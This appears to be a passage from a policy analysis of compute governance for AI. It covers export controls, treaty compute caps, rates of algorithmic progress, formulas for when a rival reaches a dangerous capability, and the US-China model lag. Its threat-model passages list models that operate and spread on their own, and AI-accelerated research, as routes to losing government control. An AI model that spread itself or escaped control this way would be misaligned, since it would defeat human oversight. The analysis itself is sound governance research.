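While the weights stay in one company's data centers, governments still have something to control. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the data center so that the weights cannot leave, and closely monitoring what the model does there. Outsiders can use such a model over the internet, and the company can refuse dangerous requests. But limiting chips to slow connections would no longer help inspectors, because that method is designed to let chips run models. Inspectors would have to look for forbidden uses or verify that chips ran only approved models.

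Once a model's weights are published, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Theft has the same effect, and the owner may not find out. If only a few people have the weights, the authorities might stop them from spreading, but could not be sure that nobody had made another copy. Restrictions on training don't affect people who already have the weights. To stop them from running the model, a government would have to control every cluster of a dozen or so chips, which Barnett thinks could become effectively impossible. For a government worried about terrorists, this problem matters more than how many chips China can buy.

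### Which failures a government can undo

Barnett identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and sorts them by how easy each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches to AI and gains from running models longer; development of a dangerous model; release of a dangerous model; release of models that can operate and spread on their own |
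| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research limits; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of states to accept inspections; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

Everything in the top row is information, either a method people have learned or a file they can copy. Officials who lose track of chips can at least look for them. Political failures are mostly easier to repair, but they can do permanent damage in the meantime. If two governments refuse inspections for three years and then change their minds, they can still sign a treaty, but they can't undo the training of any dangerous model completed in those years.

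Barnett adds that nobody will be able to recognize the point of no return in advance, because no one knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model can do until it is trained. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, and to keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, even if they never impose a cap. These steps cost much less than a ban and would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI down or enforce safety rules.

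### Is a cap worth its costs?

Critics of compute caps object that compute is the wrong thing to restrict. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that training compute is a very imperfect guide to risk and should not determine whether a developer may go ahead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends a more modest use of compute, as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators can measure it before training starts, and tests of the models themselves can then determine what safeguards they need.

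Scher and colleagues use compute to make a decision that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against basing on compute. They say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and afterwards may be too late. This is a good argument if a single model could destroy humanity. It is much weaker for a danger such as help with biological weapons, where a company can train a model, test it privately and add safeguards before anyone outside uses it.

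The treaty would also have other drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues warn that extreme control of compute threatens privacy, exposes commercial secrets and concentrates power. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty carries some of these risks, and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They reply that the alternative concentrates power more, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave ten or fewer people in control of it. That reply will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is close. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues themselves saw no political will for the treaty in Washington or Beijing.

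The technology for checking compliance isn't ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as chips that securely count their own operations, are the least developed. It cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Scher and colleagues would use human inspectors in the meantime, which is possible with current technology but requires governments to let foreign officials into their data centers. Waiting for the chips would be risky without limits on research. If research cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, that compute would fall by a factor of at least 400 before the chips were widespread.

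## Why the same progress can meet one goal and defeat the other

Research that makes a compute cap less effective does not close the gap between two countries that both use the results. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) made a similar argument about data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. They found it only partly true that methods needing less data would let small companies catch up with large companies that have more of it, because the large companies can apply the same methods to their larger collections. Pilz and colleagues extended the argument to computing power in 2023.

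### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues model a developer that spends *i* on training. Hardware prices determine how many operations that buys, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and the available methods determine how well the trained AI performs, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Performance is therefore a function of spending, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), and its graph is a rising curve that shifts every year as chips get cheaper and methods improve.

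The shift lowers the cost of any given level of performance, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training a program to classify pictures in the ImageNet collection with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The shift also raises the performance that any given budget buys, which they call the performance effect. A developer who still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a better program than the 2017 one. Because the same shift causes both effects, a government can't have one without the other.

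In the Capability X example, the biggest spender reaches the capability first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and then an individual. By the time the individual has it, the biggest spender is far beyond X and may have discovered a Capability Y that nobody else has. All three now have X, but their ranking hasn't changed.

In the example, budgets stay constant, everyone has the same methods, and people can use only models they have trained themselves. For export controls, it makes sense to count compute instead of money, and to track chips and methods separately. A country that can't buy Nvidia's chips gets little benefit when they become cheaper, but it can still use better methods.

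### Two formulas

Consider a rival that has too little compute to train a model with some capability. It would need *X* times as much as it has. Each year, better methods divide the requirement by *g*, and the rival's own compute grows by a factor of *s*. After one year the shortfall is *X* / (*gs*), and after *t* years it is *X* / (*gs*)ᵗ. The rival reaches the capability when the shortfall is down to 1, which happens after

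*T* = ln *X* / (ln *g* + ln *s*) years.

The leader's compute doesn't appear in this formula. Once the methods are available, the rival's arrival date depends only on its own chips and on how fast the requirement falls.

The rival's lag is the time since the leader was as capable as the rival is now. At the start, the leader has *r* times the rival's compute, and its total grows by a factor of *h* a year. Methods multiply the value of both totals by *g* a year. The lag *L* at time *t* is therefore the number for which

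(*hg*)ᵗ⁻ᴸ = (*sg*)ᵗ / *r*.

The left side is what the leader could do *L* years earlier, and the right side is what the rival can do now. Taking logarithms and solving for *L* gives

*L* = [ln *r* + *t*(ln *h* − ln *s*)] / (ln *h* + ln *g*).

Progress in methods, *g*, does not appear in the top line because both countries benefit from it equally. Whatever its value, the lag grows whenever the leader adds compute faster than the rival does. To keep the rival from ever reaching the capability, a government would have to hold *gs* at 1 or below. If methods improve threefold a year, the rival's compute would have to shrink by at least two-thirds every year. Refusing export licences can't shrink it, because the rival keeps the chips it already has.

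### Three years in one world

The following numbers are illustrative. The leader has just reached a dangerous capability and has ten times the rival's compute, so *r* and *X* are both 10. Methods improve threefold a year. The leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rival's, held back by export controls, grows 1.25-fold.

| Years | Leader's compute for each unit the rival has | Rival's lag in years | Rival's compute as a share of what the capability now requires |
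|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 1.5 | 38% |
| 2 | 40 | 1.8 | 141% |
| 3 | 80 | 2.2 | 527% |

An official who wants to keep the rival behind has succeeded, since the ratio has grown eightfold and the lag has nearly doubled. But the rival reached the capability after about 1.7 years, and by the third year it had five times the compute it needed.

The starting lag of 1.1 years is less than half the two and a half years that a 10 to 1 ratio implies when only chips count. The leader's models of a year ago were built with worse methods as well as fewer chips, so the rival can match a more recent model than it could if only chips had improved.

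The arrival date depends heavily on *g*. The rival would need more than ten years with no progress in methods, and eleven months with tenfold progress a year. In both cases the ratio still reaches 80 to 1, and the lag still nearly doubles, whatever its starting length. Even a complete embargo, as in the earlier example with 10,000 chips, would delay the arrival only to 2.1 years.

A growing lead still has some value to an official worried about a fixed capability. If a second capability requires ten times the compute the leader has at the start, the leader reaches it after 1.1 years and the rival after 3.5. That gap is 2.3 years, compared with 1.7 for the capability the leader already had. A government therefore has more time between seeing a danger in the leader's models and facing it in the rival's when the danger is further off.

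### Do both countries get the new methods?

In the example, both countries get every improvement at the same time. If the leader instead keeps some methods secret, its methods might still improve threefold a year while the rival's improve only twofold. The rival then reaches the dangerous capability after 2.5 years instead of 1.7, and after three years it is 2.8 years behind the leader instead of 2.2. Secrecy therefore helps with both goals, but it only delays the rival in reaching the capability.

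In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much developers' methods differ. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of questions from many academic subjects. They separated the effect of compute from improvements shared by all developers and from the advantages of particular companies. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft, which specialised in small models, got about 60 times as much.

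At the frontier these differences mattered much less, because the compute behind the best model had grown almost 5,000-fold. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the top models. Methods mattered far more for reaching a modest score with little compute, and company secrets contributed about as much to this as shared progress did. So a rival that learns none of the leader's secrets could take considerably longer to reach a fixed capability. The study relies on outside estimates of compute for many closed models, but its main results hold without them. It also leaves out models that reason at length before answering, which now matter a great deal.

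Both formulas also assume that a new method helps large and small developers in the same proportion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that some of the most important methods help large developers more. They trained small models with the transformer and with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that the methods introduced between 2012 and 2023 reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360 at 2023 compute levels, but by a factor of less than 100 for very small models.

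In the extreme case, all new methods would be like this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which better methods help only until they need more compute than is available. A country that stopped adding chips would improve for a while and then stop. Withholding chips could then keep a rival below a fixed capability permanently, so it would be a far better policy than the example suggests.

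The measured effect is too weak for that, at least when one country has ten times the other's compute. The tested methods gave about an 8-fold gain at 10¹⁵ operations, compared with the 3,360-fold gain at roughly ten million times as much compute. If that difference is spread evenly over the range, each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubled the gain from eleven years of research. A hobbyist would lose most of the benefit, but a state with a tenth of the leader's compute would lose only about half. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large clusters because their employers were building them. Researchers in a country short of chips would have good reason to look for methods that need less compute.

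Some improvements help the country that is behind more than the leader. Tucker and colleagues distinguish between improvements that multiply what a developer has and improvements that add a fixed amount to it. If a leader has 100,000 chips and a rival has 10,000, a method that triples the value of every chip leaves the ratio at 10 to 1. An improvement equivalent to 50,000 extra chips for each would cut the ratio to 2.5 to 1. Tucker and colleagues treat transfer learning, in which a developer reuses what a model has learned elsewhere, as additive. A rival that builds on a foreign open-weight model gets this kind of help, so open-weight models can hurt both goals.

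### Ceilings and diminishing returns

A growing lead in compute doesn't help if there is nothing left to improve. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and a thousand times as many chips would add very little. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. The leader reaches it first and slows down, while the access effect keeps helping the others until they catch up.

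Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar will happen to language models in general. They start from the measured relation between training compute *C* and loss, a model's error in predicting text:

loss = 1070 *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7.

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes. The rest shrinks slowly, and halving it takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

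They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every model, with one whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold a year). On these figures, the difference between their models' losses peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years and narrows to 0.09 after ten, even though the bigger spender is by then using more than 300,000 times as much compute. An older estimate of the returns to compute would put the peak at around ten years.

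Under their formula, the gap in loss between the leader and the rival shrinks by about a tenth over the three-year example, even though the leader's advantage in chips grows eightfold. An official could therefore honestly report either that the rival was falling further behind or that it was catching up.

Diminishing returns are therefore a serious objection to the frontier-relative goal, but they don't help anyone pursuing the fixed-capability goal. When a rival reaches a capability depends on the compute it requires, not on how much the leader gains from using more. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson conclude that restricting total compute may not stop frontier capabilities from becoming common. They see a "governance window" in the early years, while only a few large organisations have the most powerful models and can learn to handle them safely.

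Their evidence for convergence is weak, and they call it inconclusive. On MMLU-Pro, models that were cheap to use had been catching up with the best ones. But when they compared models by size, which is closer to what their training argument is about, the gap appeared constant or growing. They are also unsure whether the argument applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data made by other models, since such models are no longer just learning to predict human text.

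### When a small advantage is still worth having

Whether convergence matters depends on what people use the models for. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system that completes a task correctly 99 percent of the time. Improving that by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9 percent, raises the expected number of tasks before the first failure from 99 to 999. For someone who wants a program to work for days without supervision, the number of tasks before a failure matters more than the percentage.

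*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from *Meek Models*, turns this into a general test. A measure is "meek" if the gap between a fast-growing developer and a slower one eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, is meek. A measure with no limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, provided its growth is reasonably regular. The double logarithm grows very slowly, rising by only 0.7 when compute goes from 10²⁰ operations to 10⁴⁰. The length of task that a model can complete grows much faster than that, so on that measure the leader stays ahead.

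The gap between the same models can thus shrink on one measure and grow on another. In chess, for example, a program on any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra computing power doesn't help with that. But when two programs play each other, the one with more computing power can still have the advantage.

Fogelson and colleagues argue that export controls limiting a rival's compute can preserve a gap indefinitely when more performance is always useful, but only delay the rival when performance beyond some level adds little. They put several dangerous capabilities in the second case, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, because much of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses a threshold. But they warn that a gap can widen for years before it closes, so recent trends may be a poor guide to which case applies to a capability.

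Staying ahead matters most clearly in contests. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, where a slightly faster trader can take the whole profit, and lawsuits, where the side with the better argument wins. If better methods help both sides equally, the same side still wins. This argument answers *Meek Models* only where the prize goes to whoever is better, and *Meek Models* accepts that competitive games may be an exception. Staying ahead does not keep a capability away from a rival who can cause harm without winning any contest.

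A weaker reply is that the leaders' investment keeps rising. Pilz and colleagues point out that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, which widened their lead over everyone else. But Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson already assume that the leader's spending grows exponentially, and the gap in loss still closes in their model. Companies also have to earn back what they invest. Fogelson and colleagues note that if customers stop paying much more for better models, the leaders may stop outspending others so heavily, and the gap in compute could shrink too.

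### If AI speeds up AI research

The reply that would matter most if true is that a leader could use its models to invent better methods and keep them to itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the conjecture that once AI has automated AI research, any gap in capability can only grow, so even a small lead could become insurmountable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the possibility that better software could compress years of progress into months without new chips.

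Cunningham and colleagues calculated what it would take for this kind of acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They estimate that raising research effort by a given percentage makes methods more efficient by about the same percentage, and that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. The acceleration sustains itself if each added point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

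They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, a gain that came while the company's models improved by 16 points. Fourfold is probably too high, which would put the true return further below the threshold. But the return appears to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

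If the leader crosses the threshold, its methods might start improving tenfold a year while the rival's continue to improve threefold. After three years, the leader's combined advantage in chips and methods would then be nearly 3,000 to 1, instead of 80 to 1. The rival would still reach the original capability after 1.7 years, because the leader's faster progress doesn't affect the rival's own chips or methods. The rival might reach later capabilities sooner than the formula predicts, because by then it could train models as good as those that first sped up the leader's research, and use them to speed up its own.

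A shortage of chips would limit how far a rival could automate AI research. AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues think a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back automated research, although the evidence on how easily extra researchers can substitute for compute is inconclusive. If extra researchers can't make up for the shortage, export controls would slow the rival's progress in methods as well as limit its supply of chips, and the *g* in its arrival time would be smaller than the leader's.

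## How fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls

Barnett's range of threefold to sixtyfold a year combines studies that measured different things. The low figure comes from language models built between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The high figure comes from models released between 2023 and 2025 and measures how quickly later developers matched scores others had already reached.

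### Catching up and moving the frontier

Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ operations to train the first model that can do some task, and a year later another developer does it with 10²⁴. The compute needed for that capability has fallen tenfold. Researchers call this catch-up algorithmic progress. Its rate is the one that matters for keeping a dangerous capability out of reach, because it determines when the chips a country already has become enough to train a model with it.

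Progress at the frontier is the improvement in the leader's newest models that comes from better methods rather than extra chips. Together with growth in compute, it determines how fast the leader advances. It is hard to measure because it requires estimating how well older methods would have performed with an amount of compute they were never tested on. Measuring catch-up requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

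Catching up can be much faster. A follower knows the capability is possible, often knows roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the outputs of the leader's model, while the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

A faster fall in the compute needed for a given capability also affects the goal of keeping a rival behind, though less. In the earlier three-year example, the compute needed to match the leader's past models fell threefold a year, and the rival ended 2.2 years behind. If it fell tenfold a year, the rival would end 1.4 years behind, still nearly double the starting lag of about 0.7 years. How much more the leader could do by then depends on how fast the frontier advances.

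### Threefold a year, from 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 models, a little under half of them transformers, and fitted a single formula to all of them:

loss = *E* + *A* / (*pN*)ᵃ + *B* / (*qD*)ᵇ.

Here *N* is the model's number of parameters, *D* is the amount of text it learned from and *E* is the error that no model can remove. The factors *p* and *q* represent the quality of the methods and grow exponentially with the calendar year. If *q* doubles, a developer gets the same benefit from half as much text. From the growth of *p* and *q*, the researchers calculated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell about 2.7-fold a year, which most people round to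 three.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists a similar result for programs that classify pictures: the computing power they needed halved every nine months. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data widened the interval for the language-model figure to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

In the formula, *p* and *q* depend only on the date, as if every developer in a given year had equally good methods. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how this can bias the estimate. Companies with the best methods may be able to win customers with modest amounts of text, while weaker companies compensate by using more. Large datasets then tend to go with poor methods, so extra text looks less useful than it is. Gains that came from more text are counted as gains over time, which makes progress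 look too fast. If the companies with the best methods also have the most text, progress looks too slow. In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate was 45 percent a year, but a moderate correlation between good methods and large datasets produced an estimate of 16.5 percent if it was positive and 93 percent if it was negative.

Whitfill thinks the overestimate may be large. The exponent *b* is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same, but about 0.04 in the historical data. If selection explains the whole difference, the estimated growth rate of data efficiency is about nine times too high. Applying the same correction to the overall threefold figure would leave progress of about 13 percent a year.

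Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the experiments and the historical data could differ for many other reasons. Other evidence makes 13 percent a year hard to believe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did five years earlier but does far better on a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies twofold to fivefold progress a year.

### Estimates from newer models

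Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* and the quality of its methods *b*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way, so that only compute varied, and got 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. They left out models known to have learned from stronger ones, so this figure is closer to the rate of progress at the frontier than to the rate of catch-up.

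The weak point of the estimate is *k*, which comes from just twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The computing power needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year if *k* is taken from Llama 2, and twentyfold if it is taken from Llama 3.1.

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues also measured catch-up directly. For each narrow band of capability, they found the first model to reach it, listed the later models that reached it with less compute than any before, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell by a median of tenfold a year, but the rate for individual bands ranged from twofold to 400-fold. They consider the method unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that month to a full year would imply that methods were improving more than 200-million-fold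 a year.

Aaron Scher, a co-author of the treaty proposal on superintelligence, used the same method in December 2025 and put more trust in it. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and their average scores on ten common tests, then drew a separate line for each of a dozen score levels. On the median line, the computing power needed fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted by Scher's confidence in each line was nearly 60-fold, but only about 25-fold without one line at 30,000-fold. Epoch AI records Scher's forecast for the following year as 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

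Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba suggest that rates like these are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and performed better. However, it needs more computing to run because it reasons at length before it answers, so part of the apparent saving in training is computing shifted from the developer to the user.

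Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that Scher's result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. Shah argued that their developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, so almost any later model would look like a breakthrough by comparison. When Scher removed both models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median did not change. Shah withdrew the claim that the two models were responsible for the result, but still held that a method whose answers vary so widely is unreliable. Shah added that newer models look better than they are because developers train them with popular tests in mind and because test questions leak into the training text.

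The disagreement was small. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, and forecast that the computing power needed would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

Anson Ho, the lead author of both earlier studies, reviewed all these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Almost none of the studies account for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason, because companies publish little about the compute it takes. An earlier estimate put the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, so the older figures are probably too low for today's models.

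### How much comes from better data

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, methods would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that changes in model design can account for that, since the two models are not very different in design. Following Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Ho credits much of the gain to better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the text heavily and add text that other models have written for the tasks they care about. Millidge also sees signs that new model designs and training methods have begun to contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024.

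*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) supports the argument about data. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ operations per model, newer data alone reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the six years, and newer recipes alone reduced it 3.7-fold. The gains overlap, so using the newest of both reduced it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

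That is much slower than threefold, but it comes from small models. An H100 at full speed could do 10¹⁹ operations in under three hours, and some newer recipes only help in bigger models. The experiment also excluded post-training, text written by other models, and data that companies buy from experts. The result is therefore more a floor for progress in small models than an estimate for frontier ones.

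Two other recent figures fall in between. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's accuracy by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the price of using open-weight models, as opposed to training them, fell 3.2-fold a year at a fixed score on a hard science test, after allowing for cheaper chips.

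For a government trying to keep a capability out of reach, better data is as much of a problem as better algorithms. Anyone can download the best dataset in Patel and Han's experiment. But Patel and Han point out that most public datasets like it are selections from the same scrape of the web, and that filtering can improve a fixed collection only so far. If the gains from filtering run out, a country with frozen hardware would depend more on data that costs money to produce or data generated by models.

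### What a frozen stock can use

Gundlach and colleagues found that large developers gained most from new methods, which also casts doubt on the yearly rates. They attribute 88 percent of the gain they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from the LSTM to the transformer and to a better rule, adopted in 2022, for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Both changes help more as training runs grow. Everything else they tested, such as better optimizers and ways of keeping training stable, gave a total gain of only 2.6-fold.

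A developer can therefore appear to make steady progress without inventing anything. Suppose a company trains a larger transformer every year with the same methods. Its models become about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs of equal performance, because the transformer's advantage grows with size, but its methods are no better than those behind the previous year's transformer.

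If much of the measured progress came from growing compute, a country whose stock of chips is frozen would miss those gains, and the computing power it needs for a given capability would fall more slowly than the published rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute might substantially slow algorithmic progress for the same reason.

How much this should reassure a government depends on whom it wants to stop. At the study's smallest scale, 10¹⁶ operations, which an H100 can do in ten seconds, methods improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than chips did. But the large scale, where the gain reaches 3,360-fold, is only 1.3 × 10²² operations, which sixteen H100s could do in less than ten days. A state with 10,000 chips is already far past the point where the transformer and the new rule improve efficiency. It would miss only the gains that require larger runs than it can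 manage, and nobody has measured how large those gains are.

The numbers are shaky. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to runs many thousands of times larger. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" in the Epoch AI review. An earlier version of the paper put the total gain at 6,930-fold, about twice the present figure. The experiments also don't cover data or post-training, so they can't show whether gains from those sources depend on scale.

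According to Patel and Han, better data may even help small models more than large ones. A small model has limited capacity, so its developer has to choose the text carefully, while a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. If they are right, filtering most helps the developers with the fewest chips.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers short of chips would look harder for methods suited to small training runs. Academic laboratories already do some of this work. DeepSeek, which has had trouble getting enough good chips, invented 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued in its V3 model, although Barnett warns that companies tend to cite their own work. The 700-fold improvement at GPT-2's level also shows that small training runs are still becoming more efficient.

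None of this proves that small-scale methods exist for every dangerous capability, and AI agents do not yet make them easy to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by the evaluation group METR in which agents tried to speed up a small training run. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but gained almost nothing more once they had spent a few thousand dollars. The argument from scarcity is a good reason for a government not to expect progress to stop when the supply of chips does, but it doesn't show that a country with frozen hardware would improve as fast as the rest of the world.

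### Would a shortage of chips slow the research?

Even the transformer needed little compute. According to Barnett's catalogue, the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips from 2016. One H100 could repeat them in about eleven hours.

A cap on the number of chips can stop research that a cap on total operations would allow. ZeRO, a way of spreading a large model over many chips, took almost no calculation to develop, but its inventors needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s to test it, so a limit of eight chips per laboratory would have stopped them.

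By 2028, if recent growth continues, the typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and, unless its compute is negligible, 10²⁴ operations. The superintelligence treaty would allow training runs of up to that many operations. A thousand H100s is about a two-thousandth of China's chip stock at the end of 2025, if smuggled chips made up a third of that stock, so export controls would leave Chinese laboratories with room for many such projects at once.

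The published papers may leave out much of the compute used to develop AI models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Companies have to test ideas at large scale because many that work in small models fail in big ones. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a method that looks unimpressive in a small test may prove as important as the transformer. A laboratory without enough chips would therefore find it harder to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

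Under export controls, however, researchers in the United States can still run the large tests, and researchers in China can learn which methods work from whatever US researchers publish. Nobody could legally run those tests under a worldwide cap. The same shortage of compute should therefore slow new methods more under a worldwide cap than under export controls, unless the leading companies keep their results secret.

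### From yearly rates to dates

For an actor with frozen hardware and a tenfold shortfall, the crossing-time formula depends only on the rate of catch-up.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Basis | Time to close a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Small models, 2019–2025 (Patel and Han) | 5.1 years |
| 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 1.0 year |
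| 16-fold | Scher's median for catch-up | 0.8 years |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 0.6 years |

Ho's 80 percent interval, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, means that the computing power needed for a given capability could take anywhere from 3.3 years to seven months to fall tenfold. A cautious official would plan for seven months, because tightening a control after someone has gained the capability doesn't take it away.

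Lowering Scher's highest figure for the fall in required computing power from 60-fold to 16-fold a year gives a government only about three more months, so the dispute over that figure matters less than its size suggests. At the low end, a rate of 1.57-fold instead of threefold gives it three more years. The most useful thing to find out is therefore whether progress slows sharply for an actor that can no longer add chips.

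## How long withholding chips delays a capability

The delay from a chip control is the time between when an actor would have reached a capability without the control and when it does so with the control. Nobody observes the first date, so analysts have to calculate it or infer it from evidence.

Suppose an actor has a tenth of the compute it needs to train a model with a dangerous capability. Its compute grows 2.5-fold a year if it can buy chips freely and 1.25-fold a year under export controls. The arrival-time formula used earlier gives these results, and the differences between them may be slightly off because of rounding.

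| Yearly fall in required compute | Months to arrive without the control | Months to arrive with it | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 20.2 | 41.0 | 20.8 |
| 3-fold | 13.7 | 20.9 | 7.2 |
| 10-fold | 8.6 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | 5.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

Withholding chips delays a capability less when methods improve quickly, because better methods then close most of the gap regardless of the chip supply. A complete embargo, which stops the actor's compute from growing, would delay the capability by 11 months with threefold progress in methods, but by only 3.4 months with tenfold progress.

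The delay is also longer if the government acts early, while the actor is still far from the capability. Every figure in the table doubles if the actor starts 100 times short instead of ten. Smuggling shortens the delay. If it raised the actor's growth under the control from 1.25-fold to 1.8-fold a year, the delay at threefold progress would fall from seven months to less than three.

### One copy or a million

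An actor that wants to run the model for a whole army, or for a hundred million customers, faces a longer delay than one that only wants to train it. Suppose the actor has a hundredth of the chips it needs, and the computing power needed for each answer falls 3.2-fold a year, like the price of using open-weight models. It closes the gap in 2.2 years if it can buy chips freely and 3.3 years if it can't, a delay of 13 months. The delay for training the first model is 2.4 months if the computing power needed for training falls tenfold a year. The larger shortfall doubles the delay, and the slower fall in the computing power needed nearly triples it from there.

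This second delay applies even to an actor that downloaded or stole the weights instead of training its own model. It matters if the danger comes from running the model at scale, as with thousands of hacking agents working at once or a state automating its own AI research, but not if one copy is enough to cause the harm.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The gap has ranged from four months to 14. DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini from April of that year. A lag measured this way is shortest just after a strong Chinese release and grows until the next one, which probably explains some of the range.

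The US government makes its own estimates at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The evaluators treated models like students sitting an exam. They assumed that the chance of a model with ability *θ* solving a task of difficulty *δ* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)),

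and found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. They then compared each model's ability with the trend for the best publicly released American models.

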